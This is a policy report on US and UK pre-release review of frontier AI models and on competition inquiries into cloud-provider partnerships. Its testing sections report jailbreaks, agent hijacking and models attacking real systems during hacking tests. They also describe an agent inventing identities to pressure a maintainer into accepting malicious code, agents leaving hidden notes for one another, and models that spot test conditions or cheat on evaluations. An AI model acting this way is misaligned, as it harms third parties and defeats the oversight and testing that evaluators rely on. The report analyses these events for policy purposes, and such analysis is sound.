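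Some open-model developers don't want the exemption. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models with an implied government seal of approval, and they were unsure whether they could submit their own models for review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a related complaint, that only the big companies have read the rules. A large provider can ask an official whether its next model is likely to be covered, while a smaller one that was not at the meeting has to guess and may find out only when it is ready to launch.

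A coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, but the White House had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records on 7 August and sued when it did not get them. In its complaint, quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, the nonprofit calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

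In September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged this a very partial disclosure. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index, which lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The narrower request also covered the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the framework.

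The government withheld the seven pages under three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which protect classified information, information that other statutes keep secret, and privileged internal communications. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone has since classified part of the document. The third normally protects advice and drafts, so it is an odd basis for withholding a framework that officials called complete and reviewed with companies.

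There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A published hacking benchmark would help attackers choose a model and let providers train their models to score just below the threshold. Those reasons do not apply to the length of a review, the grounds for extending it or the process for contesting a decision.

### The Accord of 29 September

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The White House responded with another voluntary agreement, which covers how companies supervise their models but not when they release them.

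On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it independently, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

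The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable it had agreed with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets it out:

| What each company has promised | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
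| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The Accord does not require a company to hold back a model. The auditor has no deadline, and a provider could launch a model on 1 January before its auditor had examined anything. The Accord could still affect launches if boards choose to wait for their auditors' reports.

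Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". So far, the Accord is linked to pre-release review mainly through the people who run it. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines, wrote the Pentagon's risk memorandum on Anthropic. Companies that sign a voluntary promise to the task force are therefore dealing with an official who has already helped to exclude a provider from defence work.

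### Launches since August

No government review is publicly known to have changed the date of a major launch since the framework was finished. Providers have released GPT-6, Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in that time. This is weak evidence that reviews no longer delay releases, because the framework operates under confidentiality terms and the government does not publish a list of the models it has reviewed. Providers may also have built the 30 days into their schedules.

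OpenAI itself caused the clearest hold-up of the autumn. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Customers never got that model, whereas the government's request over GPT-5.6 delayed their access by about 13 days. In November, Anthropic also decided on its own to postpone its next model by six weeks.

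These cases show that the government isn't responsible for every late model. If OpenAI had said nothing about its tests, an outsider could easily have concluded that the secret framework had blocked GPT-6.1 Astra. Publishing the start and end dates of each review would prevent that mistake without revealing anything about a model's abilities.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress called the arrangement a de facto licensing system after the GPT-5.6 preview. Conner's list of open questions about the framework shows how much it depends on officials' discretion. Critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of R Street told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that was more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

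The government's review of GPT-5.6 resembled licensing, in which a company needs permission before it acts and is penalised for acting without it. In June, officials decided which customers could have the model, and OpenAI waited for them to finish testing before selling it to anyone else. Another provider had just lost two models after resisting a request to withdraw them. The Commerce Department's export chief later told Congress that providers now know what tools his bureau has. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, concludes that the process had no legal basis and relied on government pressure and on companies probably calculating that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

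A formal licence would at least give the applicant more protection. It normally comes with published criteria, a written decision and a way to appeal, none of which OpenAI had in June.

The administration's defenders can point out that the order rules out a mandatory licence and that the White House said companies decide when to release. They can also argue that a delay as short as thirteen days was justified if the model could help attackers break into a hospital or a power company, and that the preview let some companies use it in the meantime. De Mooy accepts that pre-release review is reasonable in principle, because governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses.

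Recent events are also evidence that the danger is real. OpenAI's models attacked the Hugging Face platform in July, at most about two weeks after GPT-5.6's public launch. But the attack began in internal testing. According to a conference account that Nolan summarises, the company's researchers traced it to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model started leaving notes for one another in a software repository. A review of nearly finished models starts too late to catch such behaviour, so the attack is a better argument for supervising internal use than for delaying a launch.

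If a provider declined the review and launched a covered model without consequences, that would be good evidence that the review is voluntary, but no such case is publicly known. The closest case is Fable 5, which launched before the framework existed and was shut down three days later. However, the shutdown followed a reported flaw in the model's safeguards, and Anthropic had given the model to government testers before launch, so the case does not prove that officials would punish a refusal.

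The review is therefore voluntary in law, but a provider that refused would be taking a serious risk. Thierer's word "arbitrary" fits the evidence better than "burdensome" does. The one delay with known dates was brief, and OpenAI might have imposed part of it anyway. But on 26 June, OpenAI had no way of knowing how long the restriction would last or what would end it. Altman told his staff that he hoped for a broad release a couple of weeks later. He turned out to be right, but customers had no firm date to plan around.

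### What Congress could settle

Some critics accept the review but want Congress to write the rules for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, argued against private rules in a post that Nolan quotes: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

De Mooy proposes a maximum length for a review, after which the provider could release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Each review would end in one of a few fixed outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a limited release, with written reasons. A provider could appeal to a different authority. The government would publish yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, the length of the reviews and their outcomes.

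De Mooy also wants providers to be able to predict whether a model will be covered before they finish training it. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. An earlier federal rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A provider knows this number in advance, unlike its model's score on a secret test. But the count is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computation, and cheap additional training can make a finished model much better at hacking. De Mooy would use a public threshold to decide which models officials look at, and classified tests to decide which of those are dangerous. Export controls on encryption worked in a similar way, with published limits on key length and secret methods of assessment.

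Several bills cover parts of this:

| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 | Require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations | A bill in early August |
| FRONTIER Act | Put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework | A new bill with bipartisan sponsors in early August |
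| AI Incident Reporting Act | Make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and committees after a report of a serious incident | A bill in early August |

De Mooy is the source for the details of the first and third, and Nolan for those of the second. The law firm Pillsbury also described a bipartisan discussion draft in June that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. The Accord's signatories wrote at the end of September that it might eventually make sense to turn their promises into law, which suggests they did not expect Congress to act soon. Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and he could veto a bill he disliked.

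Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". CAISI, a civilian office, did the testing that preceded the launch of GPT-5.6. One objection to civilian oversight is that the NSA knows far more about hacking than any civilian agency, but the NSA could supply the classified tests while a civilian agency made the decision and answered for it to Congress.

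Legislation would also have drawbacks. A statute takes far longer to change than a framework, and its definitions could be out of date within a year. It would probably make the review compulsory, including for providers that are not reviewed now. Reviews can also come to take the full time the law allows, since an official who has 30 days has little reason to finish in 13.

Even so, a deadline with release as the default would have helped OpenAI's customers in June. A 30-day limit starting with the preview would not have brought them GPT-5.6 any sooner, but they would have known on 26 June that the wait would end by 26 July unless the government gave a legal reason to extend it.

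## What government testers find in the models they examine

The 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 benefited customers if testers used it to find a problem that OpenAI then fixed. Government testers have found serious problems in other models, including some that the provider's staff had missed. But some of their best findings came after launch or from months of testing during development.

### The testers and their access

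CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). MeriTalk dates its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

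The agreements let CAISI examine a model before and after its release. Providers often hand over a version with weakened safeguards, or none, so testers can measure everything the model can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen on classified systems.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of unreleased models. NIST doesn't say how long an evaluation takes, how many people work on it, or how often one has led a provider to change anything.

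Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also works with providers voluntarily. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI has run the same hacking tests since 2023, so it can compare new models directly with old ones. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave government researchers access to their models, misuse classifiers and training data, according to CyberScoop. Testers with this access can find weaknesses that an ordinary attacker, who sees only the finished product, might never reach.

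### Attacks on the safeguards

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. Its team used early access to learn how the system was built, later attacked the released version, and found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which planted instructions take over an AI agent. The full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

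OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them, but this was after launch, so customers had been using a vulnerable product. Because the repair was so quick, a long launch delay would have helped only by giving the testers more time with the finished system.

AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again, with meetings roughly every week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain classifiers. OpenAI presumably made at least some of these repairs before each launch, though it does not date them individually.

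OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". The record of these months supports that conclusion, though a company that would rather not wait for official tests has an obvious reason to reach it. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also credits the government research with concrete security improvements at both companies, but NIST was describing its own office's success.

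The tests of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 are a better argument for delaying a launch. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it drew forbidden answers to every malicious hacking query that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final ones worked because the version it received for checking had a configuration problem.

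OpenAI released the model anyway. Its own outside testers had also attacked the safeguards, and the company says the final version blocked every serious jailbreak those testers had confirmed. This is somewhat reassuring, but AISI had found its attack independently, and nobody outside the company confirmed the repair. A retest before release would have checked whether the repair worked, and since the original attack took six hours, the delay might have been only days.

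Government tests of GPT-5.5's capabilities added less new information than tests of its safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, the model completed 14 of 15 simulated attack scenarios, and Irregular, a private security laboratory, found it stronger than its predecessor. CAISI also found that it beat earlier GPT models on hacking exercises, though its experts saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex when they probed the model by hand.

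### Mythos on the attack range

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview were also about ability. Anthropic said it kept the model from the public because the model was so skilled at hacking. That claim was also good advertising, so an outside measurement was useful even if it revealed no flaw to fix.

One of the institute's two kinds of test was the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

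Each of these exercises tests a single skill, but a real attack combines many, so AISI also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

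| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never completed; 16 of 32 steps on average | Not reported |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Never completed |
| GPT-5.5 | Completed in 1 of 10 attempts | Never completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

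The May results come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, and the GPT-5.5 results come from OpenAI.

These networks had no defenders watching them, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

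The testers confirmed Anthropic's judgement that Mythos was unusually capable at hacking. The danger came from that ability itself, so there was no flaw to fix before launch. A result like this can justify restricting a model to chosen customers, but it doesn't show when the restriction should end. The model will be just as good at hacking a month later, though defenders may by then have repaired some of the software it could attack.

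The May retest shows how quickly a result can go out of date. Within about a month, a newer version under the same name had doubled the first version's score on one range and completed another that the first version had failed. Clearing the April version would have given little assurance about its successor. AISI's forecasts went out of date just as quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

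### Models that attacked real systems during tests

The July attack on Hugging Face was one of several cases, disclosed in the summer of 2026, in which models taking hacking tests attacked real computers. OpenAI's models also entered the company's own research systems. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used only internally, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so no pre-release review would have covered it.

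Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. One incident happened in January and came to light only in August.

AISI, a government tester, ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of those runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

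Supporters of review have good reason to cite these events, because the tests revealed dangerous new behaviour. AISI calls it "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", and OpenAI described its own incident as a "warning shot". AISI has no model to sell and had to admit embarrassing mistakes, which counts against the suspicion among some commentators, reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that this was a stunt to advertise the models' power.

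The incidents are weaker evidence for a review before launch. When AISI ran its challenge in late July, Mythos 5 had been available to selected customers since June, apart from a suspension that month, and GPT-5.6 had been on public sale for over two weeks. AISI wrote that it had never seen such deception so clearly before, so any tests it had run before those launches had not revealed it. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

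When the models misbehaved, AISI and Anthropic were also running them without the filters that ordinary customers get. Anthropic later checked three of its four incidents and found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result suggests that the behaviour was a greater danger inside laboratories than among customers.

The tests themselves created much of this danger. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could fetch the tools a human attacker would have, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when its general security system flagged an odd data transfer. It stopped everything within about an hour. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to treat the task as having no legitimate solution.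 OpenAI had a similar problem. Its exercise included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, about nine weeks into the pause, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing that week, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. Because AISI's tests are voluntary, no provider had to wait for them. If British law had required AISI's approval before a launch, one accident at the institute could have delayed every frontier model by two months.

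Testers can avoid such accidents by keeping models inside a simulation. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. But a model may detect the simulation. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident for its newer models, those models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The company could not tell how they would have behaved if they had thought the targets were real.

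### What a short test can miss

AISI also capped each attempt on its ranges at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and found that Mythos was still improving when it reached the cap. An attacker with more money could let the model work for longer, so the published score is closer to a minimum than a maximum, at least for a network as poorly defended as the simulated one.

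The US framework's 30-day window has the same problem. People keep finding better ways to use a model for as long as it is on sale, and computing time may get cheaper. Extending the window to 60 days would catch a little more of this. Retesting the model every few months would probably catch much more without delaying its release, and CAISI's agreements already allow tests after release.

Other errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may get credit for a skill it lacks. Models also increasingly recognise that they are taking a test. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, found clear signs of this in GPT-5.5's written reasoning in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4.

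AISI's test scores are imprecise. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of its expert tasks on the first try, with a margin of error of 15.9 points, while GPT-5.4 solved 52.4%, with a margin of 19.2 points. The two ranges overlap widely. Both scores correspond to whole numbers out of 21, so the set of tasks was probably small. An official could not confidently tell from a test like this whether a model had crossed a threshold of, say, 60%.

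More tasks and longer tests require more people. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and is probably larger now. CAISI's staffing is harder to establish, but its leadership has been unstable. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reports that the government's cost-cutting had gutted its security teams before the president ordered more testing. A small team can still find important flaws, as CAISI did in ChatGPT Agent, but it can't examine every new model from five providers at that depth. Government testers had already examined Fable 5 when researchers at Amazon reported the disputed flaw, within days of the model's launch.

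Outsiders also have trouble judging the tests. The NSA's director both oversees the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not take money from AI developers, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, so the tests could stay secret. The paper concedes that another assessor would take extra time, so making reviews more reliable could also make them slower.

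CAISI's civilian tests used to be easier to judge because the office published some of its results, including an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story that the administration told CAISI in June to pause public reports while officials carried out the executive order. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to release the research in a letter published on 30 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). At about that time, CAISI was testing GPT-5.6 while customers waited for the model.

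In July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. But the public has to rely mostly on what providers choose to disclose about the American models that the reviews delay.

### Measuring the harm a delay prevents

No published study estimates how much harm a week of delay prevents, though the quantity is easy to define. Let H₀ be the harm that would follow if a model launched on its planned date, and H₁ the harm that follows if it launches w weeks late. The harm prevented per week is then:

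(H₀ − H₁) / w

A model launches only once, so nobody can observe both the harm that occurs with a delay and the harm that occurs without one. The harm with a delay must include any attack that succeeded because defenders were also waiting for the model. If there were many such attacks, the delay would have done more harm than good.

A study would therefore need a comparison group. Models just below the NSA's threshold might work, because they would be nearly as capable as the covered ones but would not be reviewed. Officials could also set the length of each review at random, for example between 10 and 30 days. Both designs would be limited because only a few companies build frontier models and serious attacks are rare. The study might take a decade, and by then its first results would be about models no longer in use.

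Measuring how many flaws the testers miss would be quicker. Suppose CAISI and AISI examined the same model separately, CAISI found 10 serious flaws, AISI found 8, and 4 of these were on both lists. AISI would have caught 40% of CAISI's flaws. If it caught 40% of all flaws, its 8 would imply a total of 20. The two teams together would have found 14, leaving about 6 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other. If the teams repeated the count every week, officials could see when few new flaws were being found and further delay stopped being useful.

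To show whether finding a flaw prevented harm, the provider would have to record whether its own staff already knew about the flaw, when they repaired it, and whether the repair delayed the launch. It would also have to search its usage logs for people attempting the same attack after launch, especially on older models that still had the flaw. Providers already hold most of this information and could share it with independent researchers in confidence, without publishing the attacks.

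## Official inquiries into cloud partnerships and investments

The biggest cloud companies supply much of the money and computing power that AI providers need to build frontier models. Competition authorities have read the unpublished contracts for these deals. The authorities' published findings describe a contract term that can hold back a launch, but they do not identify any model that was released later because of an inquiry.

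### How a cloud partnership works

Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in the provider of an imaginary model called Larch, and the provider promises to spend $800 million of it renting the investor's computers. The provider gets the computers it needs to train Larch, and the investor gets a stake in the provider. Most of the investor's cash also comes back as cloud revenue, although it has to build and run the computers.

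Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, call this "circular spending". The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report, collects the sums that companies and the press had made public by January 2025:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
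| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had reportedly invested in Anthropic. One cloud company reasoned in an internal document that such a deal carried little risk, because if the developer ran out of money, the cloud company could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

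The investor may also take a share of the developer's revenue, including from sales made outside the investor's cloud. Some of the contracts also give it early knowledge of the developer's work. FTC staff found that some cloud companies had access to model specifications, training methods and weekly revenue figures. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

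Cloud partnerships differ in whether they are exclusive. Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider in 2019. Gambacorta and Shreeti described a similar condition on Amazon's investment in Anthropic, but British officials who read that contract called the computing arrangement non-exclusive. Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Google also provided it with cloud services.

### When the contract holds back a launch

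At least one of the three partnerships required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as current as those on its own service, so it could not release a new model on its own service first. If Larch's provider were ready on 2 March but the cloud company needed until 16 March to install the model, everyone would wait 14 days.

This clause places a direct hold on a launch, imposed by a private company rather than a government. The FTC's staff did not name the partnership or report whether the clause had ever delayed a model. The clause also benefits cloud customers, who get the model as early as anyone else. One cloud company listed simultaneous availability as its "core ask" in negotiations.

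Exclusive cloud agreements can keep a finished model from some customers for much longer. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft's control over computing power had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that use other clouds. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) redacts the details of what Microsoft did, so outsiders cannot calculate how long any customer was delayed.

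A partnership can slow other developers too. In late 2023, some waited months to rent AI chips from the major cloud providers. One cloud company wrote that year that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. The partners' large orders may have contributed to this shortage, though the FTC's staff did not establish how much. But without the partnerships, OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to wait for chips too. The CMA accepts that such deals can bring models to market faster.

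Ending a partnership could also slow a developer down. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Software written for one kind of AI chip may not run on another, and Amazon and Google offer their own chips only through their own clouds. A regulator that ordered a developer to leave its cloud partner immediately could easily delay the developer's next model longer than any review in this field has so far.

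### The FTC's study

The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers from companies without accusing them of anything. On 25 January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company. It published its report on 17 January 2025. Section 6(b) doesn't let the FTC stop a deal or a product launch, and the companies kept releasing models during the inquiry. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and OpenAI launched its reasoning model o1 in December 2024.

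The commissioners disagreed about how to interpret the findings. FTC chair Lina Khan said in the agency's press release that partnerships by big technology firms "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson supported only part of the report and stressed AI's promise for growth and productivity. He replaced Khan as chair three days later. That August, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance uncertain.

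The report reaches no conclusion about whether anyone broke the law. It is most useful as a record of contract terms, some of which have since changed.

### Britain's three merger decisions

The CMA had more power than the FTC's researchers, because it can open an in-depth merger investigation that may end in a prohibition. But it first has to establish that a partnership counts as a merger at all. Three conditions apply:

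- One company must gain enough control over the other. The lowest level is **material influence**, the ability to affect the other company's commercial policy. Next comes **de facto control**, the ability to determine that policy, and then a controlling interest. A move from one level to a higher one also counts.
- The deal must be big enough in Britain. Either the target's UK turnover exceeds a threshold, £70 million in the two Anthropic cases, or the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service there.
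- For a completed deal, the CMA must act within four months of the deal or of the material facts becoming known.

None of the three partnerships met the test.

| Partnership | Public start | Formal start | Decision | Public start to decision | Why the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 24 April 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 27 September 2024 | 5 months | Too small in Britain |
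| Google and Anthropic | 30 July 2024 | 24 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | Under 4 months | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 8 December 2023 | 4 March 2025 | 5 March 2025 | 15 months | Influence, but no move up to control |

PYMNTS's *UK’s CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won’t Lessen Competition in AI* gives the Amazon dates, and the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) and *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) give the others. The CMA did most of the work before the formal start, while it was inviting comments and demanding documents. A company that planned only around the legal deadline would have badly underestimated the wait.

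Amazon's case was the simplest. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) finds that Anthropic's UK turnover was below the threshold and that the two companies did not reach a 25% share of supply for any goods or services. The CMA therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, though it had grounds to question this because Amazon could advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA's shorter summary of the same title adds that Anthropic had to tell Amazon first about any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer.

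Google also had a right to consult Anthropic's managers, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and Google held only non-voting shares and had no board seat. Google's computing and distribution deals with Anthropic were not exclusive. The CMA concluded in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that these ties did not give Google material influence over Anthropic.

The Microsoft case was much closer. Microsoft admitted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, but the deadline for reviewing that influence had long passed when the CMA looked into it. The CMA therefore had to determine whether Microsoft's influence had since become control. Officials suspected it had because of events over four days in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who would follow, and he returned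 as chief executive.

The CMA concluded from internal documents that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did, and OpenAI's own staff put heavy pressure on the board. Microsoft still had what the CMA called "a high degree of material influence", which it used to align OpenAI's plans with its own.

In January 2025, while the CMA was reviewing the partnership, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and took a right of first refusal instead. OpenAI could then buy capacity elsewhere if Microsoft did not provide it, but still had to run its developer platform on Microsoft's cloud. The CMA gave particular weight to this change when it closed the case six weeks later.

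The law firm Macfarlanes at first found it odd that a question of jurisdiction had taken 15 months, but noted that the full decision shows the CMA had examined large volumes of internal documents in detail. Critics suspected political interference, and TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who blamed Big Tech for persuading the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. The one-day gap between the formal start and the decision is poor evidence of this, because the CMA had already done the work. The government was pressing regulators to favour growth, but the looser contract is enough to explain the outcome.

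### Brussels, and the inquiries since

In January 2024 the European Commission began checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI fell under EU merger rules. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, announced in June that it did not, because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. In February 2024 the French competition authority opened a broader study of generative AI, which covered investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

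Regulators have since focused more on the cloud market itself. The CMA was already investigating it when it closed the OpenAI case, as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) noted. In July 2025 the CMA's inquiry group recommended that the authority consider using its newer digital-markets powers on Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether the two companies' cloud services should come under the EU's rules for powerful digital platforms.

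These inquiries cover matters such as the cost of switching cloud providers, not model launch dates. As of early December 2026, none of the three authorities is publicly known to have blocked or unwound any of the three partnerships.

The CMA has also extended merger review to deals in which no company is bought. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the team at the AI developer Inflection and licensed its technology. The CMA cleared the deal but treated it as a merger, which the law firm Weil called a significant expansion of the authority's jurisdiction. Similar deals may therefore face a review that the companies hoped to avoid.

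### Foreign investors and the review clock

Governments screen foreign investment to determine whether a buyer or investor could threaten national security. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, examines foreign takeovers and some smaller stakes in sensitive technology companies. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers British investors as well as foreign ones. Anyone acquiring more than 25% of a company in a listed sensitive field, such as AI, must get approval first, and a deal completed without it is void.

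| Stage | CFIUS | British Act |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 45 days | 30 working days |
| Deeper investigation | 45 more days | 30 more working days |
| Extension | 15 days, in extraordinary circumstances | 45 working days, or longer if the buyer agrees |
| Final decision by the president | 15 days | Not applicable |

The full American process can take 120 days, and the British stages add up to 105 working days, or about 21 weeks. Both can last longer in practice. The 120 days start only when CFIUS accepts a complete filing, and companies that run out of time often withdraw and file again. The British count pauses while the government waits for information it has formally demanded.

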